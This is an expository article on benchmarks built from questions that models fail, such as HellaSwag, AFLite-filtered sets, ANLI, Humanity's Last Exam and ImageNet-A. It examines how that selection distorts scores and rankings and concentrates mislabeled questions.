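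Selection helped people reach their score of 95.6%. On the questions made from video captions, they had first scored only 60%, because some machine-written endings were quite plausible. Zellers and colleagues replaced such endings over several rounds and kept the questions on which workers agreed most, which raised the human score to 94%. BERT-Large's score on these questions also rose, from about 26% to 52%, so the gap between people and BERT grew by about eight points.

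The difficulty also depends on which model does the filtering. Before any human checks, BERT-Large scored about 41% on how-to questions it had filtered itself and 63% on those filtered by a smaller version of BERT. Zellers and colleagues want benchmarks to change along with the best models, so they don't treat this dependence as a flaw. They suggest building a new set in the same format once models solve the current one.

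### Removing the most predictable questions

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, starts from finished questions and removes some of them. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for questions about which of two people or things a sentence refers to. For example, if Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, which of them had less time to get ready for school? The algorithm works as follows:

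1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, and use it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Train many simple classifiers to predict the answer from these numbers, each on a different random part of the questions.
3. Score each question by how often the classifiers that didn't train on it predict its answer correctly.
4. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a threshold.
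5. Repeat until fewer than that number reach the threshold, or too few questions remain to train on.

This example shows one round on ten invented yes-or-no questions. The representation records only whether a question contains "never", "often" or neither, so there are three groups. Each classifier trains on eight questions and predicts the answers to the other two. Its prediction is the most common answer among the training questions in the same group, and a tie or an empty group counts as a miss. There are 45 possible held-out pairs, and each is used once, so each question gets nine predictions.

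| Questions | Word | Correct answer | Correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | never | no | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| 5 to 7 | often | yes | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 8 | often | no | 0 of 9 | 0% |
| 9 | neither | yes | 0 of 9 | 0% |
| 10 | neither | no | 0 of 9 | 0% |

With a threshold of 75% and a limit of four removals per round, seven questions reach the threshold and the procedure removes the four "never" questions. It then stops, because six questions remain and training needs eight. But we can't tell from the scores why the "never" questions were predictable. Their writers may have habitually used the word when the answer was no, or the questions may have been easy.

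For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers judged 53,000 of them valid. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of the valid questions to train the language model and ran AFLite on the other 47,000, with 64 classifiers per round, a threshold of 75% and at most 500 removals per round. After filtering, 12,282 questions remained. Many of the removed questions had a giveaway. In one, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, and the question was which man was weak. A classifier can answer this by matching a negative word with the person described negatively.

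Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to several existing datasets, including SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They filtered SNLI three times, using representations from three models. The table shows accuracy on each version. ESIM is an older type of network, and RoBERTa is an improved BERT.

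| Tested | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

Filtering also shrank the training data from 550,000 examples to about 92,000 in the RoBERTa version, but this explains little of the drop. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of that size.

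Le Bras and colleagues argue that the original scores were inflated and that the filtered sets measure ability more accurately. Their best evidence comes from HANS, a separate test where models do badly if they rely on shared words. On one part of it, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 46.3% after training on a filtered third. RoBERTa had apparently learned some bad shortcuts from the removed examples.

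RoBERTa's true accuracy on the task is probably between 62.6% and its original score, which shortcuts probably inflated. The filtered set probably leaves out some easy questions that RoBERTa understands. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples along with the flawed ones. People, who presumably weren't using the same shortcuts, also scored ten points lower on the filtered set.

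### People writing against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used model-in-the-loop collection to build ANLI, a dataset with the same task as SNLI. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds.

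When the model failed, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. The builders discarded the example if the writer and the checkers still disagreed. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed failure. Only confirmed failures could enter the test sets, while the training sets also included attempts the model got right.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger filter model, partly on the examples they had just collected:

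| Round | Filter model | Confirmed failures, as a share of all attempts | Average tries | Filter model's score on the round's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, with more training data | 8.6% | 6.4 | 20.4% |

The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources, which probably made the round harder for the model. The failure rate on Wikipedia passages, the only kind in the first two rounds, fell further, to 6.9%.

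BERT scores zero in the first round "by design", as Nie and colleagues put it. In the later rounds, the program picked one of the RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. An example that fooled one model didn't always fool the others, but their scores were still well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses common to that type of model.

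The calculation of the false lead assumed a fixed pool of questions, which ANLI didn't have. A writer who sees that the model handles negation well will try something else, so the filter model influences what people write as well as which examples survive. Scores on the discarded attempts would be enough to recover an unbiased figure for a fixed pool, but not for ANLI.

*Beat the AI* (2020), the paper behind AdversarialQA, applied adversarial writing to reading comprehension by having people write questions about a passage to try to fool a model. Dynabench, a 2021 platform, hosts this kind of data collection so that people can keep adding examples that fool existing models.

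### Screening questions from experts

Humanity's Last Exam used a similar method with experts. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and others with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors therefore had good reason to look for topics on which models do badly, and to try again when a model answered correctly.

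Fewer than one in five attempts passed the model screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the remaining questions, and the organizers and trained experts approved the final selection. The filter models weren't trained on the submissions, and contributors faced the same kind of screening throughout, so there were no rounds like ANLI's.

Three of the filter models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, later scored 2.7%, 4.1% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute these non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers. They chose not to remove the questions that a model got right on the second try. They also warn that small changes near zero are poor evidence of progress.

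GPT-4o could have scored that low with different accuracies on the full pool of submitted questions. By the formula *a*(1 − *r*), a model that could answer 20% of the pool would score 2.7% on its own failures if its two runs had a correlation of 0.865, and so would a model that could answer 5% if the correlation were 0.46. These figures are only illustrative, because the real screening involved several models at once. A published pass rate for each model on all the submissions would help to distinguish these cases.

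### Making whole tasks harder

For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) selected whole tasks, rather than single questions, based on model failure. They began with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). By 2025, the best models scored above 90% on that set. Kazemi and colleagues designed a harder replacement for each task and tested it on two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model built for reasoning. They kept changing or replacing the task until both models scored below 70%.

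One of the old tasks was to decide whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. Making the expressions longer barely affected the reference model, because it wrote a line of Python code to work out the answer. Kazemi and colleagues then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

This selection is milder than the exam's, because a task keeps the questions that the reference models answer correctly. Luck also matters less. Nearly all the finished tasks have 200 questions, and a score near 70% then has a standard error of about three points. If the builders tested drafts of a similar size, few tasks could have passed the cutoff by chance.

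Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference model inevitably tilts the benchmark toward certain kinds of failure. If their model hadn't used Python, they might have stopped at the longer expressions, which would have been too easy for models that do. They also say that "a fair comparison of the reference and non-reference models may not be possible". The reference reasoning model scored 20.2% overall, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which a few very low task scores pull down sharply. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from how the tasks were made.

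They expect the unfairness to disappear once newer versions of the reference models come out. Most of it probably would, since the correlations Chen measured within model families were only slightly higher than those between families. But expecting all of it to disappear seems too optimistic, because a new version may inherit some of the old one's weaknesses.

### Whether repeated rounds keep helping

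Nie and colleagues hoped that rounds like theirs could go on indefinitely, with the model getting stronger and the test harder each time. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked whether models would keep improving even under ideal conditions.

Their theory assumes a fixed collection of all the cases that matter. In each round, model builders train a model that gets at most a fraction ε of the current dataset wrong. Annotators then find all of that model's errors in the full collection. The next dataset mixes the starting data with the errors of every model so far, for example in equal parts. At the end, all the models vote on each case.

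Suppose ε is 5% and the starting data represent the full collection well. The first model is wrong on at most 5% of cases, and these make up half of the second dataset. The second model is wrong on at most 5% of that dataset, which means it is wrong on at most 10% of the first model's errors. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, of all cases. A third model, trained on the errors of both, is right on most of the cases where they disagree. If we work through all three pairs of models in this way, the majority vote is wrong on at most 6ε², or 1.5%, of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε².

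They also prove that more rounds may not do much better. In the worst case, the majority vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases, no matter how many rounds there are or how the builders weight the data and the votes. This is because each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of the dataset as new ones arrive. Once the dataset has twenty equal parts, a model can repeat nearly all of the first model's errors and still stay within its 5% error limit.

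With ε at 5%, the worst-case floor on the error is about 0.03%, far below the 1.5% that three rounds guarantee. Later rounds could therefore still reduce the error a lot in practice. The theorem shows only that we can't rely on them to bring it toward zero.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose a share δ of the cases, larger than ε, have random labels. No model can learn these cases, so annotators keep finding them among the errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that such cases soon make up a substantial part of the dataset, even if they are rare in the full collection. Questions with wrong answer keys could accumulate in the same way.

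A more complicated design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³. It runs three groups of three rounds and takes a vote within each group, then between the groups. However, it needs nine rounds of annotation, and its worst-case error is ε³/2.

The theory assumes that annotators find all of a model's errors, but real annotators find only some and favor the ones that are easy to think of. This assumption makes the negative results more convincing, since even perfect annotators can't prevent the stall, but it makes the three-round guarantee less relevant to real projects. The theory also assumes unlimited data and, except in the result about random labels, a model that could get every case right. It measures success on the full collection of cases, which no real benchmark has.

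To test whether the worst case could arise in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI. They kept only examples that one trained classifier had labeled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. A program took the place of annotators and gave extra weight to each new classifier's mistakes. On both datasets, the average error of the majority vote leveled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly, however many rounds followed.

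## What these test sets do to scores and rankings

Phang and colleagues measured how much a test changes with the model used to filter it. They filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 language models, then scored all 18 models on every filtered version. The models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters and included several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa. Two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, share the task of comparing two sentences. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

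Phang and colleagues filtered with a version of AFLite, which removes questions that simple classifiers can answer from a model's representations. Earlier users of AFLite had filtered training and test questions together, so a lower score could partly reflect poorer training data. Phang and colleagues filtered only the test, and every model they scored had learned from the full training set. The scored models were trained separately from the copies used for filtering, so a model didn't have to score zero on a test filtered using another copy of it. If it did unusually badly there, the likely reason was that it shared its pretraining with the filter.

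### Lower scores and unstable rankings

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the original MNLI questions. On the questions left by the strongest of the 18 filters, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. SNLI scores also fell close to the guessing level. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models still scored far above guessing. Phang and colleagues suspect that these two tasks were harder for the models to begin with, so the simple classifiers could predict fewer of their questions.

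Scores generally fell as the filter got stronger, but the weakest models did slightly better on three of the datasets. One possible reason is that weak models depend on crude shortcuts. A weak filter keeps the questions on which those shortcuts give the wrong answer, while a strong filter answers many of those questions correctly and removes them.

The order of the models also changed from one filter to the next, even when the filter and the tested model had nothing in common. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the order badly. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher. The scores on the unfiltered tests help to explain the difference:

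| Dataset | Weakest model | Strongest model | Gap between first and sixth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 60.2% | 90.8% | 1.2 points |
| SNLI | 73.4% | 93.1% | 1.3 points |
| SocialIQA | 42.4% | 81.2% | 3.8 points |
| Cosmos QA | 41.6% | 87.6% | 10.9 points |

The best models were nearly tied on MNLI and SNLI before any filtering, so small changes in their scores could reorder them. Strong filters then put all 18 models within a range of about ten points, with an average gap of 0.6 points between adjacent models. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reordering may be noise of this kind.

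When models were tested on questions filtered with their own pretrained base, nearly all of them fell several places in the ranking. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Noise can't explain this pattern, because it would move models up about as often as down, and none rose. But neighboring models were only 0.6 points apart, so a fall of five places is a difference of only about three points.

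Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, whose questions people wrote to make a model fail. About half of the 18 models scored no better than guessing on the first round, and most scored no better than guessing on the second and third, except for the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the type of model used as the filter in those two rounds, scored well below guessing. The version they tested was trained only on SNLI and MNLI, while the original filters were also trained on earlier ANLI questions. The question writers had evidently found weaknesses that RoBERTa-Large still has when trained differently, not just quirks of the original filters.

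There is less evidence on human-written questions than on AFLite, because only two of the 18 models had served as filters for such datasets. Nearly all 18 were small models that choose a label or an option, so the results may not carry over to today's chatbots.

### Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had mislabeled. They downloaded pictures in 200 categories from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if either version labeled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they kept at most 15 pictures for each kind of confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx. Then they picked clear pictures by hand.

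Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and 80 went into the test set. The whole set has 7,500 pictures, and they estimate that people familiar with the categories label about 90% of the pictures correctly.

A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, scored 2.17%. Guessing would give 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs in the same categories. Almost all the failures were therefore repeatable. By the formula *a*(1 − *r*), a score of 2.17% and an ordinary accuracy of 90% imply a correlation of about 0.98 between the old and new copies. That is far higher than is typical for language models, but the filter was unusually strict. A picture that ResNet-50 had misclassified by bad luck would probably have been classified correctly on one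 of the ten crops or exceeded the 15% limit, and so been excluded.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, but it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. Pretraining it on about 14 million images, roughly ten times the usual number, raised its score to 11.41%.

Other classifiers also did badly on ImageNet-A:

| Classifier | Score on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
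| VGG-19 | 2.11% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

AlexNet, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 weren't used for the filtering, but they scored no higher than ResNet-50, which was. The filtering therefore doesn't seem to have put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage against other models of its time. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that image classifiers share many weaknesses, but they note that models don't always do so. On a test of physical common sense, questions that BERT got wrong were not reliably hard for GPT-1, even though GPT-1 was weaker.

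### Why the scores bend

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots the ImageNet-A scores of 204 classifiers against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, however much they differed from one another. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ordinary photographs went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The figure is about 1 for ImageNet-v2, whose builders didn't select images that classifiers got wrong.

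As a simplified example, suppose every classifier ranks 1,000 photographs in the same order of difficulty and labels all of them correctly up to its own limit. Filtering out the photographs that a model with 90% accuracy labels correctly removes the easiest 900. A classifier with 80% accuracy then scores zero, because every photograph it can label correctly has been removed. One with 91% accuracy labels 10 of the remaining 100 correctly and scores 10%. In general, if the filter model's accuracy is *a*, a classifier with a higher accuracy *b* scores (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

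| Accuracy on all 1,000 photographs | Score on the 100 that remain |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% |
| 91% | 10% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% |

Above the bend, each additional point of ordinary accuracy adds 1/(1 − *a*) points on the filtered test, or 10 points here. Taori and colleagues measured a similar gain, since classifiers like ResNet-50 also have an ordinary accuracy of roughly 90% on these categories. The match can only be rough, because the ImageNet-A photographs came from different sources than ImageNet's.

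The sharp bend supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures. If classifiers made unrelated mistakes, every classifier except the one used for filtering would score the same on the filtered test as on the full one, and there would be no bend. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of ResNet-50's accuracy, so they chose the exact position of the bend instead of estimating it. But the near-zero scores below that point don't depend on this choice.

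In the example, the filtered test never ranks a worse classifier above a better one, but it gives a very misleading picture of progress. If the best classifier improved from 80% to 90% on the full set over several years, the score on the filtered test would stay at 0%. If the next one reached 95%, the filtered score would rise from 0% to 50%, though the gain on the full set would be only half as large as the previous one.

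### SWAG and BERT

BERT raised the best score on the question set SWAG from 59% to 86% just two months after SWAG came out. The HellaSwag paper (Zellers et al.) reports that the previous best model had needed SWAG's entire training set to reach 59%, while BERT passed that score after training on only 64 examples.

Taori and colleagues take this as further evidence that a filtered test may be hard only for the kinds of models that existed when its builders made it. But BERT also did very well on unfiltered tests, which weakens this evidence. Bowman and Dahl (2021) report in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that when the organizers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, asked researchers to submit tasks in 2019, they had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowd workers.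 BERT's jump on SWAG probably had more than one cause, and we can't tell how much of it came from the filtering.

BERT scored 86% on SWAG, but it could answer most of the questions from the endings alone, so that score wasn't a good measure of common sense either. When Zellers and colleagues trained BERT-Large on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag, which has the same format, the model scored only 34.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

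BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag, so comparing scores on SWAG and HellaSwag might show whether filtering lowered its score more than other models' scores. BERT-Large fell from about 87% on SWAG to 47.3% on HellaSwag, while an older model fell from 59% to 33.3%, so BERT-Large's lead shrank from about 28 points to 14. Its role as the filter could explain this, but both scores also moved toward the guessing level, which shrinks any lead, and HellaSwag uses different texts.

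### Evidence from current language models

Test builders still commonly use models to screen questions. *ARCH-B* (2026), which introduces a test for models that handle both images and text, screened 2,200 generated questions with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. Its main pool for human review was the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four models answered correctly. All four models failed on 147 of these, three failed on 256, and two failed on 610.

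These counts allow a rough estimate of the effect on scores. The four models averaged 36% on the 1,013 questions. Three or four of them answered each of the other 1,187 questions correctly, so their average on all 2,200 was between 57% and 71%. The screening lowered their average by at least 20 points. An equally good fifth model would have lost less if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. The size of its loss would depend on how similar its mistakes were, which the counts don't show.

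In M-GATE, the multilingual test that included a check of its own screening panel, the relative shifts were smaller than the sampling noise. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) looked for a related bias in tests written by language models. Models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families each wrote a test, and the paper compared each family's models with all the others on the test that family had written. The differences were close to zero, and no family came first on its own test.

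This is only weak evidence about filtering, because writing a question is different from failing on it. Even if the four families were equally good and there were no bias, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none came first on its own test. A strong family could also be at a disadvantage on its own test and still match the others there. A better check would be to see whether a family does worse on its own test than on the other three.

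Kazemi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on BIG-Bench Hard and their harder replacement. The model did worse on nearly all the new tasks, so the difficulty wasn't confined to the two reference models they had used to adjust those tasks. But all three are Gemini models, so the comparison doesn't show how much harder the tasks became for other companies' models.

The direction of the bias depends on what the builders select. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench* from harmful medical questions that a model ought to refuse. They put 3,350 candidate questions to five models and kept the 1,935 that at least two refused. This favors questions that the five models handled well, so it should raise their safety scores. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the five, stayed above 9 out of 10 throughout the later test conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 did too. It wasn't one of the five, but it may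 share some of the advantage because it comes from the same company.

### What an absolute score can mean

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman calls absolute scores on tests like ANLI "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", because a model is guaranteed to score zero on examples chosen for its own errors. He points out that a careful reader could also score 0% on a test built only from judgment questions where that reader disagreed with the majority. That score wouldn't show that the person can't read.

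Bowman mainly objects to how other researchers cite these scores. He found papers that cite ANLI without mentioning how its builders chose the questions. One claims that language models ignore negation, and another that they do poorly at numerical reasoning. ANLI can't support such general claims. If a model handled negation correctly 95% of the time, only examples from the other 5% could enter the test.

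Bowman notes that AFLite can distort scores by any amount, even though it doesn't force the filter model's score to zero. The fall in MNLI scores shows how large the distortion can be.

A high score on questions chosen because earlier models failed them still seems informative. If the questions are valid and a model answers 90% of them correctly, it can do something the earlier models couldn't. A low score shows that the model fails on those particular questions. Neither score measures how the model would do on the full pool from which the questions were chosen.

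The full-pool score can sometimes be recovered. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo propose scoring a model separately at each level of difficulty, then weighting the results to match the original pool. If 80% of a pool is easy and 20% is hard, a model that gets 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right scores 84% on the pool. On a test with 30% easy and 70% hard questions, it scores 56.5%, but weighting its easy and hard results by 80% and 20% brings the figure back to 84%.

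This works only if the hard questions in the test are typical of the hard questions in the pool. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say the original score cannot be recovered if the builders used a special method to select hard questions and nobody can reconstruct it. Choosing questions that one particular model got wrong is such a selection method. The method for recovering the score also needs some easy questions in the test, and strict filters remove nearly all of them.

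### Skills that disappear from the test

Bowman and Dahl argue that filtering can remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model has mastered a skill that the task requires, it correctly answers the questions that test that skill, and filtering removes them. A later model that lacks the skill then loses almost no points.

The effect can be large even when the filter model isn't one of the models being compared. Take a reading test with 500 questions on vocabulary, 300 on negation and 200 on numbers. The filter model gets 98%, 90% and 40% of them right, respectively, so the filtered test has 10 questions on vocabulary, 30 on negation and 120 on numbers. Numbers have gone from a fifth of the test to three quarters. The table compares two new models, on the assumption that within each skill their mistakes are unrelated to the filter model's:

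| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98% | 50% |
| Negation | 90% | 90% |
| Numbers | 60% | 70% |
| All 1,000 questions | 88% | 66% |
| The 160 filtered questions | 68% | 72.5% |

Model D fails on half the vocabulary questions and is 22 points worse overall, but it ranks first on the filtered test.

A model can top such a leaderboard simply by making different mistakes from the filter model's, and Bowman and Dahl worry that developers could exploit this. For example, a developer might avoid all the text that the filter model learned from, so that the new model's errors overlap less with the filter model's. Bowman and Dahl raise this as a possibility and don't report anyone doing it.

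In his 2021 paper on underclaiming, Bowman set aside the question of whether such tests can at least compare models with each other. In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he concluded that they can't, and called the approach "unfixably broken" for building benchmarks. Part of his evidence was the ranking study by Phang and colleagues, which he co-wrote, so the two aren't independent assessments. The study reached a milder conclusion, that adversarial construction can be a workable way to make harder tests if researchers take care to avoid the problems it found.

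### The case for collecting failures

Meta AI, where some of ANLI's builders worked, argued in 2020 that benchmarks should stop being fixed targets and that new rounds of data collection should use the best current models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues defend the same idea in *Dynabench* (2021) and answer several objections to it.

One argument for testing on failures is that a system's worst case matters much more than its average case if people rely on it for something critical. This is a good reason to look for failures, but a fixed test built from one model's failures contains the worst cases *for that model*. Another model may handle them easily and fail badly on questions the test left out. The argument therefore supports searching for each new model's failures more than it supports ranking new models on an old model's failures.

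Kiela and colleagues recommended using several filter models of different designs to reduce dependence on any one of them. They thought the problem was probably not serious yet, because ANLI scores didn't differ dramatically between models. GPT-3's results give this view some support, since it wasn't a filter for ANLI and still scored barely above chance when it saw only a few examples of the task. But Phang and colleagues later found that RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the rounds written against it. Kiela and colleagues also conceded that they couldn't account for models that don't exist yet, which they called "a very valid criticism". They hoped that a group of good current models would be a close enough substitute.

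The failures can also be useful as training data. In one project, trained analysts spent four rounds writing messages that fooled a hate speech classifier, and the researchers retrained it after each round. The final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, which is better evidence of improvement than a score on the collected messages. But Kiela and colleagues report that reading-comprehension models trained only on questions written to fool a model got worse at ordinary questions, though training on both kinds avoided the problem.

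The two sides disagree less about using the same process to measure how easily people can fool a model. Kiela and colleagues report confirmed model errors as a share of all the examples people wrote, including those the models got right. The rate was about 33% for natural language inference, the task that ANLI tests, and 44% for hate speech. Because the models' successes stay in the total, the collection process doesn't fix any model's score in advance. Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates for different tasks aren't comparable, since the models and the writing tools differed. Bowman and Dahl likewise see a place for competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each of several systems. Such a competition would treat the systems alike if each got the same writers and the same amount of effort, but people would have to write new questions for every new model.

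## Why flawed questions pile up among the failures

A model can lose a point because the question is hard, because the answer key is wrong and the model's answer is right, or because the question leaves out something needed to solve it. A test built from a model's failures therefore collects flawed questions along with hard ones.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions includes 50 flawed ones, and the model never gets credit for those. If it answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, it fails the other 95. Selecting only the failures gives a set of 145 questions, of which 50 (34%) are flawed, compared with 5% of the pool.

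In general, let *e* be the flawed share of the pool and *a* the model's accuracy on sound questions. The model's failures consist of all the flawed questions, a share *e* of the pool, and the sound questions it got wrong, a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). This gives:

Flawed share of the failures = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

With *e* = 5%, the results for a pool of 1,000 questions are:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions failed | Flawed questions failed | Flawed share of the failures | Score of a perfect model on the failures |
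|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% | 66% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% | 16% |

As the filter model improves, it fails fewer sound questions but just as many flawed ones, so flawed questions make up a larger share of the test set. They reach about half of the failures when the model's error rate on sound questions falls to the flawed share of the pool. For example, if the model answers 99% of sound questions correctly, about half of its failures will be flawed questions even if only 1% of the pool is flawed.

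Models sometimes get credit for a flawed question, for example by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key. If the model in the middle row passed 10 of the 50 flawed questions, flawed questions would make up 30% of its failures instead of 34%. Selecting the questions a model fails still raises the share of flawed ones, as long as the model fails flawed questions more often than sound ones.

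### Wrong labels and split votes

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Other researchers had relabeled all of them twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels left after any filter. By the more recent relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rose to 28% among the photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main experiment got wrong (69% by the older relabeling).

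Another 26% of those photographs had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier could name one of the others and be marked wrong. Only 11% were the kind of photograph that people who build hard tests are looking for, with a single, correctly labeled object that none of the 66 classifiers recognized.

Guo's counts also show how far the formula's assumption can be off. All 66 classifiers disagreed with the key on about a fifth of the mislabeled photographs, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. For each of the other mislabeled photographs, at least one classifier gave the same wrong label as the key. If all 66 had disagreed with the key on every mislabeled photograph, about 88% of the photographs they all failed on would have been mislabeled, instead of 61%.

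A common way to look for labeling errors is to list the items whose official labels a model scores as least likely. Guo ranked the photographs this way and took the lowest-ranked ones, matching the number that the strict filter had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels. The filter was therefore about as good at finding mislabeled photographs as a method designed for that purpose, but people who build hard tests keep the photographs it selects.

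ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, is an exception. An estimated 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet, based on a sample that one annotator labeled without seeing the official labels. After filtering for photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, its builders picked the clear ones by hand. When Guo applied the same filter to ImageNet photographs without this step, 24% of the remaining labels were wrong. The two sets of photographs came from different sources, but the careful selection by hand probably explains much of the difference.

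Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. Five crowd workers had labeled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets include only questions on which at least three agreed. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less the workers had agreed on the questions that remained. Whichever model was used, they had nearly always agreed on the questions removed in the first round.

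People may disagree about a label because the question is ambiguous, or because it is hard enough that careless people make mistakes, so low agreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applied. They suggest collecting more votes on disputed questions and scoring models on how well they predict how the votes split. They add that filtering with several models wouldn't solve the problem, because every filter they tried favored disputed questions.

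### Humanity's Last Exam

Only about 19% of the logged attempts for Humanity's Last Exam got past the screening models. If 3% of the attempts were flawed and all of those got past the models, flawed questions would have made up 16% of what reached the reviewers. The reviewers had limited means of catching flawed questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on the exam, the organizers didn't expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, because many questions were so specialized.

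In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

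The organizers responded with lower estimates. Before releasing the exam, they recruited students from top US universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions, and used the first round to find and fix common problems. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

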